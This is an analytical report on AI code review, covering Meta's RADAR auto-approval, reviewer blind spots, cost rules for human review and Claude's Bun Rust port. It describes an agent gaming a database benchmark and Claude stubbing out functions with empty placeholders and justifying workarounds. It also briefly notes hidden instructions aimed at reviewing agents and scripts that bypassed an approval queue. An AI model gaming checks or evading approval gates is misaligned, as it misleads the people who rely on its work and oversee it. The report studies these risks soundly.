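The complete procedure sent unresolved cases to a small, older model, Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure caught 76% of the wrong patches but also rejected 66% of the correct ones, mostly at that last step. When Guo and colleagues gave reviewing models the results of the official tests, two of the six models judged every patch correctly. Those same tests defined which patches counted as correct, which makes the perfect scores less impressive.

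### When every model misses the same bug

Using several models as reviewers helps most if they make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of bugs will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same bugs. Zietsman (2026) argues that models trained on similar data often share blind spots, and that a reviewer without a specification can compare the code only with itself.

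Zietsman planted five textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error, and Claude found all of them every time. The results were very different for bugs that broke industry-specific rules. Four AI tools each reviewed five functions with such bugs, five times per function, without being told the rules.

| What the planted bug got wrong | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
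| When the gas industry's day starts | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which medical code can come first | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Cost of electricity | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel function swapped the required reserves, which are 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude gave the swapped values as the official rule and marked the code correct. Gemini had the correct rule, so a second model from another company would have helped with this bug. No model caught the medical error, in which a code for the external cause of an injury appeared as the main diagnosis.

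Zietsman calls these experiments small and contrived. Two of the four tools use Anthropic models, and the tests written for the five planted bugs caught them all only because their author knew what to look for. CRBugBench is a larger comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 57.3% of the open-source bugs within five comments. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 60.8%, and combining reviews from three different models raised it to 59.8%. If those three models had missed bugs independently, at least one of them would have found about 92%. The models' tendency to miss the same bugs explains only part of the shortfall, because the agent that merged the reviews probably discarded some correct findings. On the bugs people had caught before the code was merged, the three models combined did worse than one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, did alone.

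### Should agents replace routine human review?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that an independent AI agent, rather than a person, should review most code changes, including ordinary features and bug fixes. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and cannot keep up with agents that write code faster than people can read it. Monperrus expects this pressure to make human reviewers approve code without properly checking it. People would still handle high-risk changes, new architecture, cases the agent flags as uncertain, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible.

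Yang and colleagues would let agents work alone only on narrow changes with minor consequences. For anything consequential, they advise using agents to widen the search for bugs while an accountable person makes the final decision. Both sides want people to review the riskiest changes, so they disagree mainly about ordinary changes.

Monperrus is right that human review offers less assurance than its place in the process suggests. Developers working alone found half of the planted problems, and many AI-written changes get no human review. The best agent found 64.2% of the bugs that CRBugBench's human reviewers had missed. At about $3 a review, running an agent on every change looks worthwhile for most teams.

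Removing the human reviewer is harder to justify. Of the bugs that people caught before merging, Claude Opus 5 missed about 20% within five comments and 14% within ten. Agents did worse on company code and struggled particularly with bug fixes, which Monperrus considers routine. People were better than agents at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching severe bugs. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench scores as evidence of capability, but METR's maintainers rejected many of the patches that counted toward such scores.

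The proposed safeguards also have weaknesses. Monperrus suggests requiring several independent agents to agree, but all four of Zietsman's tools approved the wrong medical code. Agents could pass uncertain cases to a person, but Claude wasn't uncertain about the fuel reserves. Monperrus describes agents' reviews as deterministic, yet Amazon Q found the gas-industry bug in two runs and missed it in three. Monperrus also acknowledges that nobody has fully solved the problem of attackers hiding instructions to the reviewing agent in the code. In the Selenium task, a mistaken comment written in good faith misled every model.

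Keeping an accountable person also has a weakness, because someone can be responsible for a decision without finding any bugs. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. They didn't test this order, but *Trusting the Tool* cites research in other settings in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Reviewing in this order takes as much human time as an ordinary review, so a busy team could do it for only some changes. The team would need to choose those changes by something other than the agent's confidence, such as the size of the change, the mix of files and the harm a mistake could do. Companies such as Meta already approve some changes without a human reviewer.

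## Meta's RADAR decides which changes a person must review

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) automatically approves some code changes, called diffs, and sends the rest to people. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain that the company needed it because developers were producing more code than their colleagues could review. In one year, the number of diffs per developer rose by 51%, and the diffs that people merged more than doubled in length. If both figures describe the same diffs, each developer now submits about three times as much code. Meta attributes over 80% of the increase to AI agents. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

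### One AI-written diff on its way through RADAR

Many of Meta's AI-written diffs come from RACER, a tool that handles routine jobs such as removing unused code. Each kind of job has a runbook, a prepared prompt with its own instructions and limits. For example, a runbook might produce a diff that deletes an unused function.

RADAR first checks the runbook that produced the diff. Over the past 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts (changes undone after landing) and few rejections by people, and landed enough diffs to judge it by. Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 diffs. Meta permanently blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas. It also blocks those with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that AI doesn't alter the testing set-up unsupervised.

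A person must review any diff that touches open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, or code that always needs extra reviews.

A model then calculates the diff's risk score, an estimate of how likely the diff is to cause a production incident. Diffs from runbooks on Meta's trusted list must be among the 50% with the lowest risk (P50), and those from other AI sources must be among the lowest 20% (P20).

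Next, an AI reviewer checks the code for safe kinds of edit, such as removing dead code or adding tests, and for danger signs, such as logic errors or security holes. To pass, the diff must contain only safe edits, and the reviewer must rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. That rating isn't a measured probability of being right. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models favour their own output when they act as judges, and notes that hiding the author's identity doesn't make two models independent.

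If the diff passes a final round of fixed checks, it waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it, and then lands. A failure at any stage sends it to a human reviewer. Diffs from other sources take different routes.

| Source of the diff | Main requirements | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed script that makes the same kind of edit everywhere | People have approved the script | None for each diff |
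| AI-generated bulk edits | Exclusions, risk score, AI review | None if the diff passes |
| A RACER runbook | The same, plus the 60-day record and daily cap | None if the diff passes |
| A person | An eligible author with an on-call team, a risk score within P5 by default, AI review | After landing, or none if the diff meets stricter criteria |

Engineers can always choose to wait for a reviewer before landing a human-written diff. Landing it first suits only changes that are easy to undo, because a colleague may find a fault when the code is already in use.

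The 60-day record is stronger evidence for runbooks that land more diffs. If a runbook lands 10 diffs a day for 60 days without an incident, those 600 diffs put its incident rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence, assuming future diffs resemble past ones. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a track record applies to one combination of model, prompts and software, so it may no longer predict the incident rate after any of them changes.

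### How well the risk score finds dangerous changes

Meta first used the score during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it stopped developers from landing changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how experts had previously listed risky parts of the codebase and Meta had blocked every change to them, even one that only added a comment. The score let Meta block only the riskier changes, and managers could still let one through for a good reason. Meta (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, developers landed more than 10,000 changes that a full freeze would have stopped, with "minimal production impact".

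Abreu and colleagues tested the score on past diffs to see how many of the incidents came from those it ranked as riskiest.

| Diffs flagged as riskiest | Incidents among them, simple statistical model | Incidents among them, language model trained on past diffs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The score has probably improved since then. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the 10% of diffs with the highest risk scores include 60% of those that cause incidents. But some dangerous diffs still get low scores.

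### RADAR's diffs cause fewer incidents, but RADAR chose them

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. Adams and colleagues report that the diffs it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

These ratios don't show that RADAR is as safe as human review, because it selects diffs that are unlikely to cause trouble. Deleting an unused function is safer than adding a payment feature, whoever reviews it. In the 2024 data, when Meta's process included peer review before deployment, the half of diffs that the simple model rated safer contained only 15.4% of incidents, so its incident rate was about one fifth that of the riskier half. With the language model, it was about one eighth. RADAR's exclusions and AI review narrow the selection further.

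The published ratios don't show whether automation raised or lowered the incident rate of the diffs that RADAR selects. These diffs had one fiftieth the incident rate of other diffs. If people had reviewed them, the rate might have been one hundredth, which would mean automation doubled their incidents, or one twenty-fifth, which would mean it halved them.

The ratios are also based on incidents per diff reviewed, although RADAR landed only 62% of the diffs it reviewed. If none of the remaining 38% landed, RADAR's incident rate per landed diff would be about one thirty-first of the rate for non-RADAR diffs. But many of them probably landed after a person approved them, so the right correction is unclear.

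Adams and colleagues give some more direct evidence. Experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that human review would not have caught any of them. This is reassuring, but the experts were judging in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed.

The evidence on loosening the threshold is weaker. Meta loosened it from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without reducing safety. But they give no approval rate from before the change, and their safety ratios combine all 535,000 diffs. Judging the change would require the incident rate for the diffs that RADAR had previously sent to people, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles. One organisation within Meta went further and set its threshold for AI-written diffs so loosely that the score effectively stopped filtering them.

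The paper also claims that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The paper may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction 77%. The reported 35% reduction in median review time is easier to interpret, though simple diffs would probably take less time even without RADAR.

A fair test would take diffs that RADAR was ready to approve and send a random half to people. Meta has run a similar randomised trial on its riskiest diffs. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5%. Half received an additional expert reviewer and a warning that authors could override only by giving a reason. In that half, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more diffs, and 10% more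 diffs ended up below the high-risk threshold. The whole process took only 0.45% longer.

Those results suggest that authors became more cautious, although reviewers spent only 1% more time looking at the diffs. A lower score helps only if the code has also become safer, and Paraspatki and colleagues didn't measure incidents.

### When a review is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a way to choose a threshold. Let p be the chance that a change is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches the fault, L the loss if nobody does, and C the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the team pays C and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses the fault, for a total of C + p(1 − d)L. The review is worth its cost when

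pL > C + p(1 − d)L, which simplifies to p × d × L > C.

As an illustration, suppose a fault would cost $20,000, a reviewer catches 60% of faults, and a review costs $100. Review then saves money on average if p, the probability that a change is faulty, is greater than 100/(0.6 × 20,000), which is about 0.83%, or one change in 120.

| Case | Review pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| The example above | 0.83% |
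| The reviewer catches only 30% of faults | 1.67% |
| A fault would cost $1,000 | 16.7% |
| A fault would cost $1 million | 0.017% |

Both p and d refer to faults that remain after the tests and any AI review. A person who finds only what the AI has already reported adds nothing, and reviewers who had seen an AI's comments tended to look in the same places. The formula omits some benefits of review, such as spreading knowledge of the code among colleagues.

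The idea goes back to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for programs that sort items into categories and may decline to answer. The rule, as stated in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), is to decline when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from declining. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, so the program should answer a yes-or-no question only if its answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. Chow's rule treats the loss from declining as fixed, but code review needs the extra factor d because the person who takes over can also be wrong. With a perfect reviewer, d is 1 and the threshold in the code review example drops to 0.5%.

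*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates of p are badly wrong. RADAR's percentiles only rank diffs against one another, so they don't provide an estimate of p. A P50 threshold lets through the safer half whether 0.01% or 2% of those diffs are faulty.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of code changes at Amazon's Prime Video had caused incidents. A risk model caught 78.8% of the risky changes in a test, and 92.6% of its warnings were correct. If the test data had the usual 5% of risky changes, about 1.1% of the changes that the model cleared would still cause an incident. That is above the 0.83% threshold in the example, so a team with those costs should review the cleared changes too. The study also found that including the number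 of lines changed made the model's predictions worse, while measures of the code's structural complexity were more useful. A team that reviews only its largest changes may therefore miss many of the risky ones.

### Other reasons to involve a person

A change can have a low risk score even though nobody has decided what it should do. For example, the Django fix for very large years was a small edit to a form, but it was unclear which text the form should return. Other triggers for human review catch such cases better, and each should come while a person can still easily change the outcome.

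| Trigger | When to involve a person | What the person provides |
|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous, or candidates disagree | Before coding if possible, otherwise before merging | The intended behaviour |
| The choice needs authority that the agent lacks | Before coding | A decision from someone entitled to make it |
| A verdict has no evidence behind it | Before merging | A further check, or a decision to stop |
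| The effect can't be undone | Just before the action | Approval of that exact action |
| An incident occurs or a random check finds a fault | After release | A decision to undo the change or tighten the rules |

When candidates disagree, the distinguishing input gives the person a specific question, which is easiest to ask before anyone builds on the wrong answer.

Adding AI reviewers can't replace a person with the authority to choose between conflicting requirements. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that must respond quickly and also encrypt every request. If it can't do both, someone has to decide which matters more, and additional agents would be working from the same incomplete requirements. People also discover some requirements late, so a company will need to add some escalation points after release. For example,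 it may realise only after an agent has paid a large refund that it wants a person to approve such payments.

An agent may also report that a repair works without having been able to test it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compared two set-ups for coding agents that ran into obstacles when checking their repairs. In both, the agents could explain that they hadn't verified the repair. One set-up also gave them a dedicated action for handing the case over and told them when to use it. Agents in that set-up made an average of about 21 fewer calls per run after the obstacle became apparent. A clear way to stop can therefore save a lot of fruitless work, although someone still has to deal with the unfinished repair.

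Jarmak recommends permanently requiring human approval for irreversible actions, however good the agent's record. The cost rule supports this. If a mistake would cost $10 million and the other numbers stay the same, review is worth its cost whenever p exceeds 0.0017%. An agent would need about 180,000 actions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that p is lower, and few teams will ever perform that many actions of this kind. Successes at a different task don't count towards that total. As Jarmak notes, hundreds of safe service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace a system's access credentials.

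When a person must approve a change matters as much as whether they must approve it. A person who first sees an irreversible change after deployment cannot prevent the damage. If an agent's plan goes beyond the request, a reviewer should see the plan before the agent writes the patch, because rejecting a finished patch wastes all the work.

### How a queue overloads reviewers

Every trigger adds changes to a reviewer's queue, and delays grow quickly as the number of changes arriving each day approaches the number reviewers can handle. If a team can review an average of 100 changes a day, and both arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from submission to verdict in the simplest queueing model is 1/(100 − arrivals per day) days.

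| Changes arriving per day | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days |
| 99 | 1 day |
| More than 100 | The backlog keeps growing |

Going from 95 to 99 changes adds 4% to the work but makes everyone wait five times as long. Above 100, reviewers have to leave changes waiting or spend less time on each.

Reviewers at one software company seem to have done the latter. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from before and after management set a target of doubling output with AI. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

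| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This suggests that reviewers handled most of the extra work by looking less closely, although a reviewer may read code and approve it without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that many defects and maintainability problems don't lead to a revert.

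The cost rule shows why rushing reviews is a poor way to save money. A careful review costing $100 is worth doing when p exceeds 0.83%. A quick glance might cost $20, but if it catches only 5% of faults, it is worth doing only when p exceeds 2%. A team with limited time would do better to review fewer changes carefully.

False alarms also take up time. Jarmak calculates that a monitor which wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will produce 10,000 false alarms per million. Jarmak also cites an experiment on detecting covert misbehaviour by agents, in which people who examined only selected cases caught about 15% more of it than people who spread their attention over everything. That experiment didn't involve code review, where the size of the benefit may differ.

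RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 diffs in a day. If it landed 62% of them, about 9,500 would be left for people to review. Rejecting diffs one by one doesn't stop similar ones from arriving. An engineer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* described blocking an AI-written pull request and receiving a very similar one a month later. RADAR's 60-day record helps because a runbook loses its eligibility if people reject too many of its diffs.

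### Checking a random sample of approved changes

When RADAR approves a diff that nobody reads, people discover a fault in it only if they later notice its effects. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fix a problem without declaring an incident. Incident counts can therefore make p look lower than it is. Reviews of the diffs that RADAR sends to people don't correct this, because RADAR considered those diffs riskier.

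To estimate p for approved changes, a team has to pick some at random and get people to review them thoroughly, preferably without telling them that the system approved the code. If reviewers caught every fault, the team could be 95% confident that p is below 0.83% after 360 reviews that found no faults. If reviewers catch only 60% of faults, the team needs 600 such reviews for the same result. At $100 each, these would cost $60,000, which is a lot for a small team but little for a company that automatically lands thousands of changes a day.

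A random sample may include few changes of the kinds most likely to go wrong. Jarmak recommends sampling those kinds more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose 90% of approved changes are simple deletions and 10% alter the program's behaviour. A team checks 300 of each and finds no faulty deletions but six faulty behavioural changes. The fault rate in the sample is 1%, but the estimate for all approved changes is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.2%. The team should also look at the two kinds separately. With the costs in the example, the deletions could continue without review, but the behavioural changes, at 2%, should return to human review.

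The team can do these checks after landing if the changes are easy to undo. Doing them before landing causes some delay but would also provide the comparison missing from RADAR's results, because people would judge a random share of the same diffs. The checks have to continue because the estimate goes out of date when the agent, the AI reviewer or the mix of work changes.

### Who answers for an approved change

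In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that reviewers wanted an identifiable person to take responsibility for AI-written code after the merge. It also cites a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, which found that 118 had policies on AI contributions and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

For a human-written diff, RADAR lets the author decide whether to land it, and the author must belong to a team that is on call for problems. Responsibility is less clear for a RACER diff that nobody has read. Jarmak argues that responsibility should go only to people who had the authority, information, tools and time to change the outcome. An engineer on duty when the diff lands may have had none of these. The people who admitted the runbook, chose its threshold and can suspend it have much more control, so they are better candidates to answer for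 its mistakes.

The same standard applies to a named human approver. Jarmak built a queue that was supposed to hold an agent's actions until a person approved them, then found that some scripts skipped it whenever a component was missing. A team can find such gaps by rejecting a change in a safe test environment and checking whether it goes through anyway.

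## The Bun rewrite relies on an existing test suite

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a toolkit that runs, tests and packages JavaScript programs. In May 2026, Sumner had to decide whether to merge a single change that added more than a million lines. Claude had just translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising the work alone. Reading one line a second without a break would have taken nearly 12 days, so Sumner read only part of the new code and relied heavily on tests the team had written for the old version.

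Zig leaves programmers to free each piece of memory themselves. Bun's code sometimes freed memory twice, used it after freeing it, or never freed it, which caused crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimates that porting the code by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, while the AI cost about $165,000 at list prices. This is an insider's account, because Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. However, Bun's code and release notes are public.

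### What the tests covered and what Sumner read

The old version of Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Its tests are written in a variant of JavaScript and run on Bun, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux, a full run makes 1,386,826 checks in 60,624 tests. Some tests check for memory leaks, and others stress Bun by opening as many network connections as the machine allows or starting about 10,000 processes.

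These numbers don't show how much of Bun's behaviour the tests cover. Claude also spent days revising the code until the tests passed, so passing them is weaker evidence that the code is correct than passing unseen tests would be.

Sumner made the main design decisions, which were to copy the old structure closely, so that the team could still recognise the code, and to have Claude translate everything at once. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, read the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

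At least two other instances of Claude reviewed each piece of new code. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and their only job was to find faults. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code had compiled without errors. Because all the reviewers were Claude, they may have shared blind spots.

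When a mistake recurred, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when asked to make the code compile, Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. It also wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

Sumner also checked that the reviewers were catching differences between the two versions and read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. Before merging, Sumner waited for every test to pass on six platforms, confirmed that the tests were really running, and tried some commands by hand.

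After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and set up fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of machine-generated inputs. The fuzzing ran Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. An unofficial digest, *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), counts 36 security issues that the project patched in the week of the merge, but doesn't say whether the port had introduced them.

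Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but that doesn't rule out edits. In a Hacker News thread, one user complained that the port had added a short pause to a test. Another replied that the pause fit the test's description, which was about reading output "after a few milliseconds". Both could be right, and someone who knew what the test was for would have to decide whether the pause was appropriate.

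### The old program supplies the expected results

AI-written code is unusually easy to check when it is a port of an existing program, because the team can run the old version on an input to find out what the new version should do. Nobody has to write a specification or predict which cases will matter.

The request to remove duplicates from a list is ambiguous when the function is new. If the task is to port an existing function that turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], the new one should do the same, and nobody has to work out what the user meant until someone wants to change the behaviour. PatchDiff's judges couldn't use the old code as a guide to the correct output for the Matplotlib patch, because it crashed.

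Both versions need to run with the same input and under the same conditions, because a program's output can also depend on the time, the network, the operating system and the order in which tasks finish. Where results vary from run to run, someone has to decide which differences to ignore.

### Four regressions that the tests missed

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Sumner explains four of them.

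| Situation | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A developer edits a file in certain React projects while the app is running | Updates the app | Fails, because the released build leaves out a necessary step |
| A text begins with a marker for two-byte characters but has an odd number of bytes after it | Ignores the last byte | Crashes |
| A project makes Bun store more than 270,272 long file names | Has room for 8.4 million | Crashes |
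| Bun lists a package called oxfmt that has an update | Prints "oxfmt" | Prints "oxfmtr" |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In the React case, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside an `assert`, a check that the program always runs. Claude translated it as Rust's `debug_assert!`, which is removed from release builds along with everything inside it. The limit on file names came from a temporary value of 64 that Claude had put in where the old code used 2,048. Claude left a comment that a later phase would replace it, but none did.

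The old version behaved acceptably in all four situations, so the team had an oracle for each, but they hadn't tried an input that would distinguish the two versions, such as a large enough project or a text with an odd number of bytes. One way to look for such inputs is to run both versions on the same generated data, as Ye and colleagues did with much smaller patches. Sumner describes comparing the two versions' code and running the old tests on the new version, but doesn't mention this kind of comparison. Fuzzing the new version alone can reveal a crash, but it wouldn't show that "oxfmtr" is wrong.

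### Old bugs, speed and unusual conditions

The old program is a poor guide where its behaviour was wrong, and the port was meant to change some of that behaviour. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes. A comparison of the two would flag each fix as a difference, and someone would have to recognise it as an improvement.

One existing test gave Bun a data file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required it to report an error rather than crash. The Rust version needed less memory for each level and could read the file, so it failed the test. Judged against the old program and its test, the new behaviour was a fault, although a user would probably prefer it.

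It is less clear how Bun should handle text with an odd number of bytes. The team went back to ignoring the last byte, which keeps existing programs working, but arguably Bun should warn the user that the text is damaged.

The old behaviour can also be unsafe. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), the release notes that Sumner published in September, describes a change to how Bun checks a website's identity. Bun used to check the site's certificate against a name that the program could set separately from the web address. It now checks the certificate against the address itself. The notes call the earlier behaviour an insecure default, but it matched one of the functions in Node.js, the older system that Bun aims to be compatible with. Another Node.js function already did what Bun does now, so the team had to choose which one to match.

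Speed and memory use need their own measurements, because two versions can return identical results while differing greatly in both. In one of Sumner's tests, Bun packaged the same project 2,000 times. The old version ended up using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. Web servers handled about 3% to 5% more requests per second with the new version. The old version provides a baseline, but people have to decide how large a slowdown they would accept in exchange for fewer crashes. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outsider's reading of the project's history, finds that work on benchmarks was merged into the port 19 times, so the team evidently didn't rely on the ordinary tests to check speed.

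Some faults appear only under conditions that a test suite doesn't reproduce. The database company Prisma pauses its customers' programs when they are idle and resumes them when a request arrives. After a pause, the old version of Bun still treated dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever without an error message. Such pauses are rare for most programs but constant on Prisma's service. According to Sumner, Prisma tested the Rust version against the same failures and it handled them well. A port that exactly reproduced the old behaviour would have kept the fault.

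### A release in stages

Sumner was confident enough in May to merge the port and commit to the Rust version, but not to publish it as a stable release.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Sumner merges the port, which then becomes available in "canary" builds for people willing to test them |
| 17 June | Anthropic ships the Rust version inside its coding agent, Claude Code |
| 20 August | Bun 1.4, the first stable Rust version, comes out |
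| 4 September | Version 1.4.1 fixes 202 issues, including 15 that the notes label as regressions in 1.4.0 |
| 5 September | Version 1.4.2 fixes two regressions from 1.4.1 |

Each step exposed the code to more people or more kinds of use. The second step was larger than it looks. In July, the programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code and concluded that the port was already running on millions of devices. Those users hadn't chosen a test version, but Anthropic controlled both products and could measure the effects. The typical start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and Sumner reports that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

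That was encouraging evidence about Claude Code, but Claude Code is a single application that uses Bun in its own way. The 15 regressions in the September notes involved much more varied uses. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could end too early. On macOS, Bun couldn't find some addresses available only through a company's private network. A download could lose its ending if the server closed the connection while the user's program was still uploading. At least five of the 15 affected named third-party packages.

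The notes don't identify which of these problems came from the port. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) lists many new features and a change to how Bun manages memory, any of which could have caused some of them. For the same reason, the lower memory and processor use it reports can't all be attributed to the port. The public record shows which problems users met after the release, but it is too limited to calculate a defect rate for the port itself.

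### Real use as the final check

Krentsel and colleagues argue that acceptable behaviour in real use is the ultimate test of software, and that every earlier check is a substitute for it. Even a formal proof covers only the written requirements and assumed conditions. They describe an agent tasked with speeding up a database. The agent's version handled six times as many operations and passed every correctness test, but it regenerated the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them, which users would soon have noticed when they saved their own data.

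Real use also makes some judgements easier, because people can often tell whether a particular behaviour is acceptable even if they couldn't have stated the rule beforehand. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend using evidence from deployment to revise the requirements, assumptions and tests. A team can do this at limited risk if it releases a change to a few users first, monitors crashes and delays, and can quickly go back to the previous version (a rollback). It can then observe whether the new version crashes on customers' machines instead of having to predict it.

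A limited release is more likely to reveal a fault if more people use it and if those affected notice and report the fault. Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000, independently of the others. If 1,000 people try the new version, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. With 100,000 people, it is almost certain that someone will be affected. But if only one affected user in 100 recognises and reports the fault, the chance that the team hears about it is still about 10%. Automatic crash reporting largely solves this problem for crashes, but not for wrong results.

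Sumner's colleague Dylan Conway describes both kinds of fault in the release notes *Bun v1.4.2* (2026). A naming error in version 1.4.1 stopped programs that used the web framework Elysia from loading, and the team released a fix within a day. The same error could produce programs that ran normally but calculated wrong values. Without the Elysia failure, the wrong values might have taken much longer to trace.

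Faults can harm users before anyone responds. The fault that ended web requests early was in the stable release for 15 days, and some users may have blamed a slow server. If one affected user in 100 reports a fault, an average of about 100 people will have run into it by the time the first report arrives. That number may be tolerable if the fault is a misspelt package name, but not if it is in a payment system.

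Rolling back to an older version of Bun doesn't correct the files that version 1.4.1 built with wrong values, so developers have to rebuild them. Upgrading can also leave errors in existing data. Version 1.4.1 fixed a bug that stored some dates in MySQL databases with the wrong time if the database session wasn't set to Universal Time. After the upgrade, a database could contain old records with wrong times and new ones with correct times.

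Observation also covers only the conditions that have occurred so far. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly until a graphics driver update leaves it with too little memory. Months of good results before the update wouldn't have revealed the problem.

People still have to interpret what they observe. Monitoring can show that requests fail more often after an update, but the same rise in errors could come from a bug in the new version or from the new version rejecting certificates that the old one should never have accepted. If the cause is a bug, the team should go back to the old version, but if the cause is the stricter certificate check, going back would restore the security hole.
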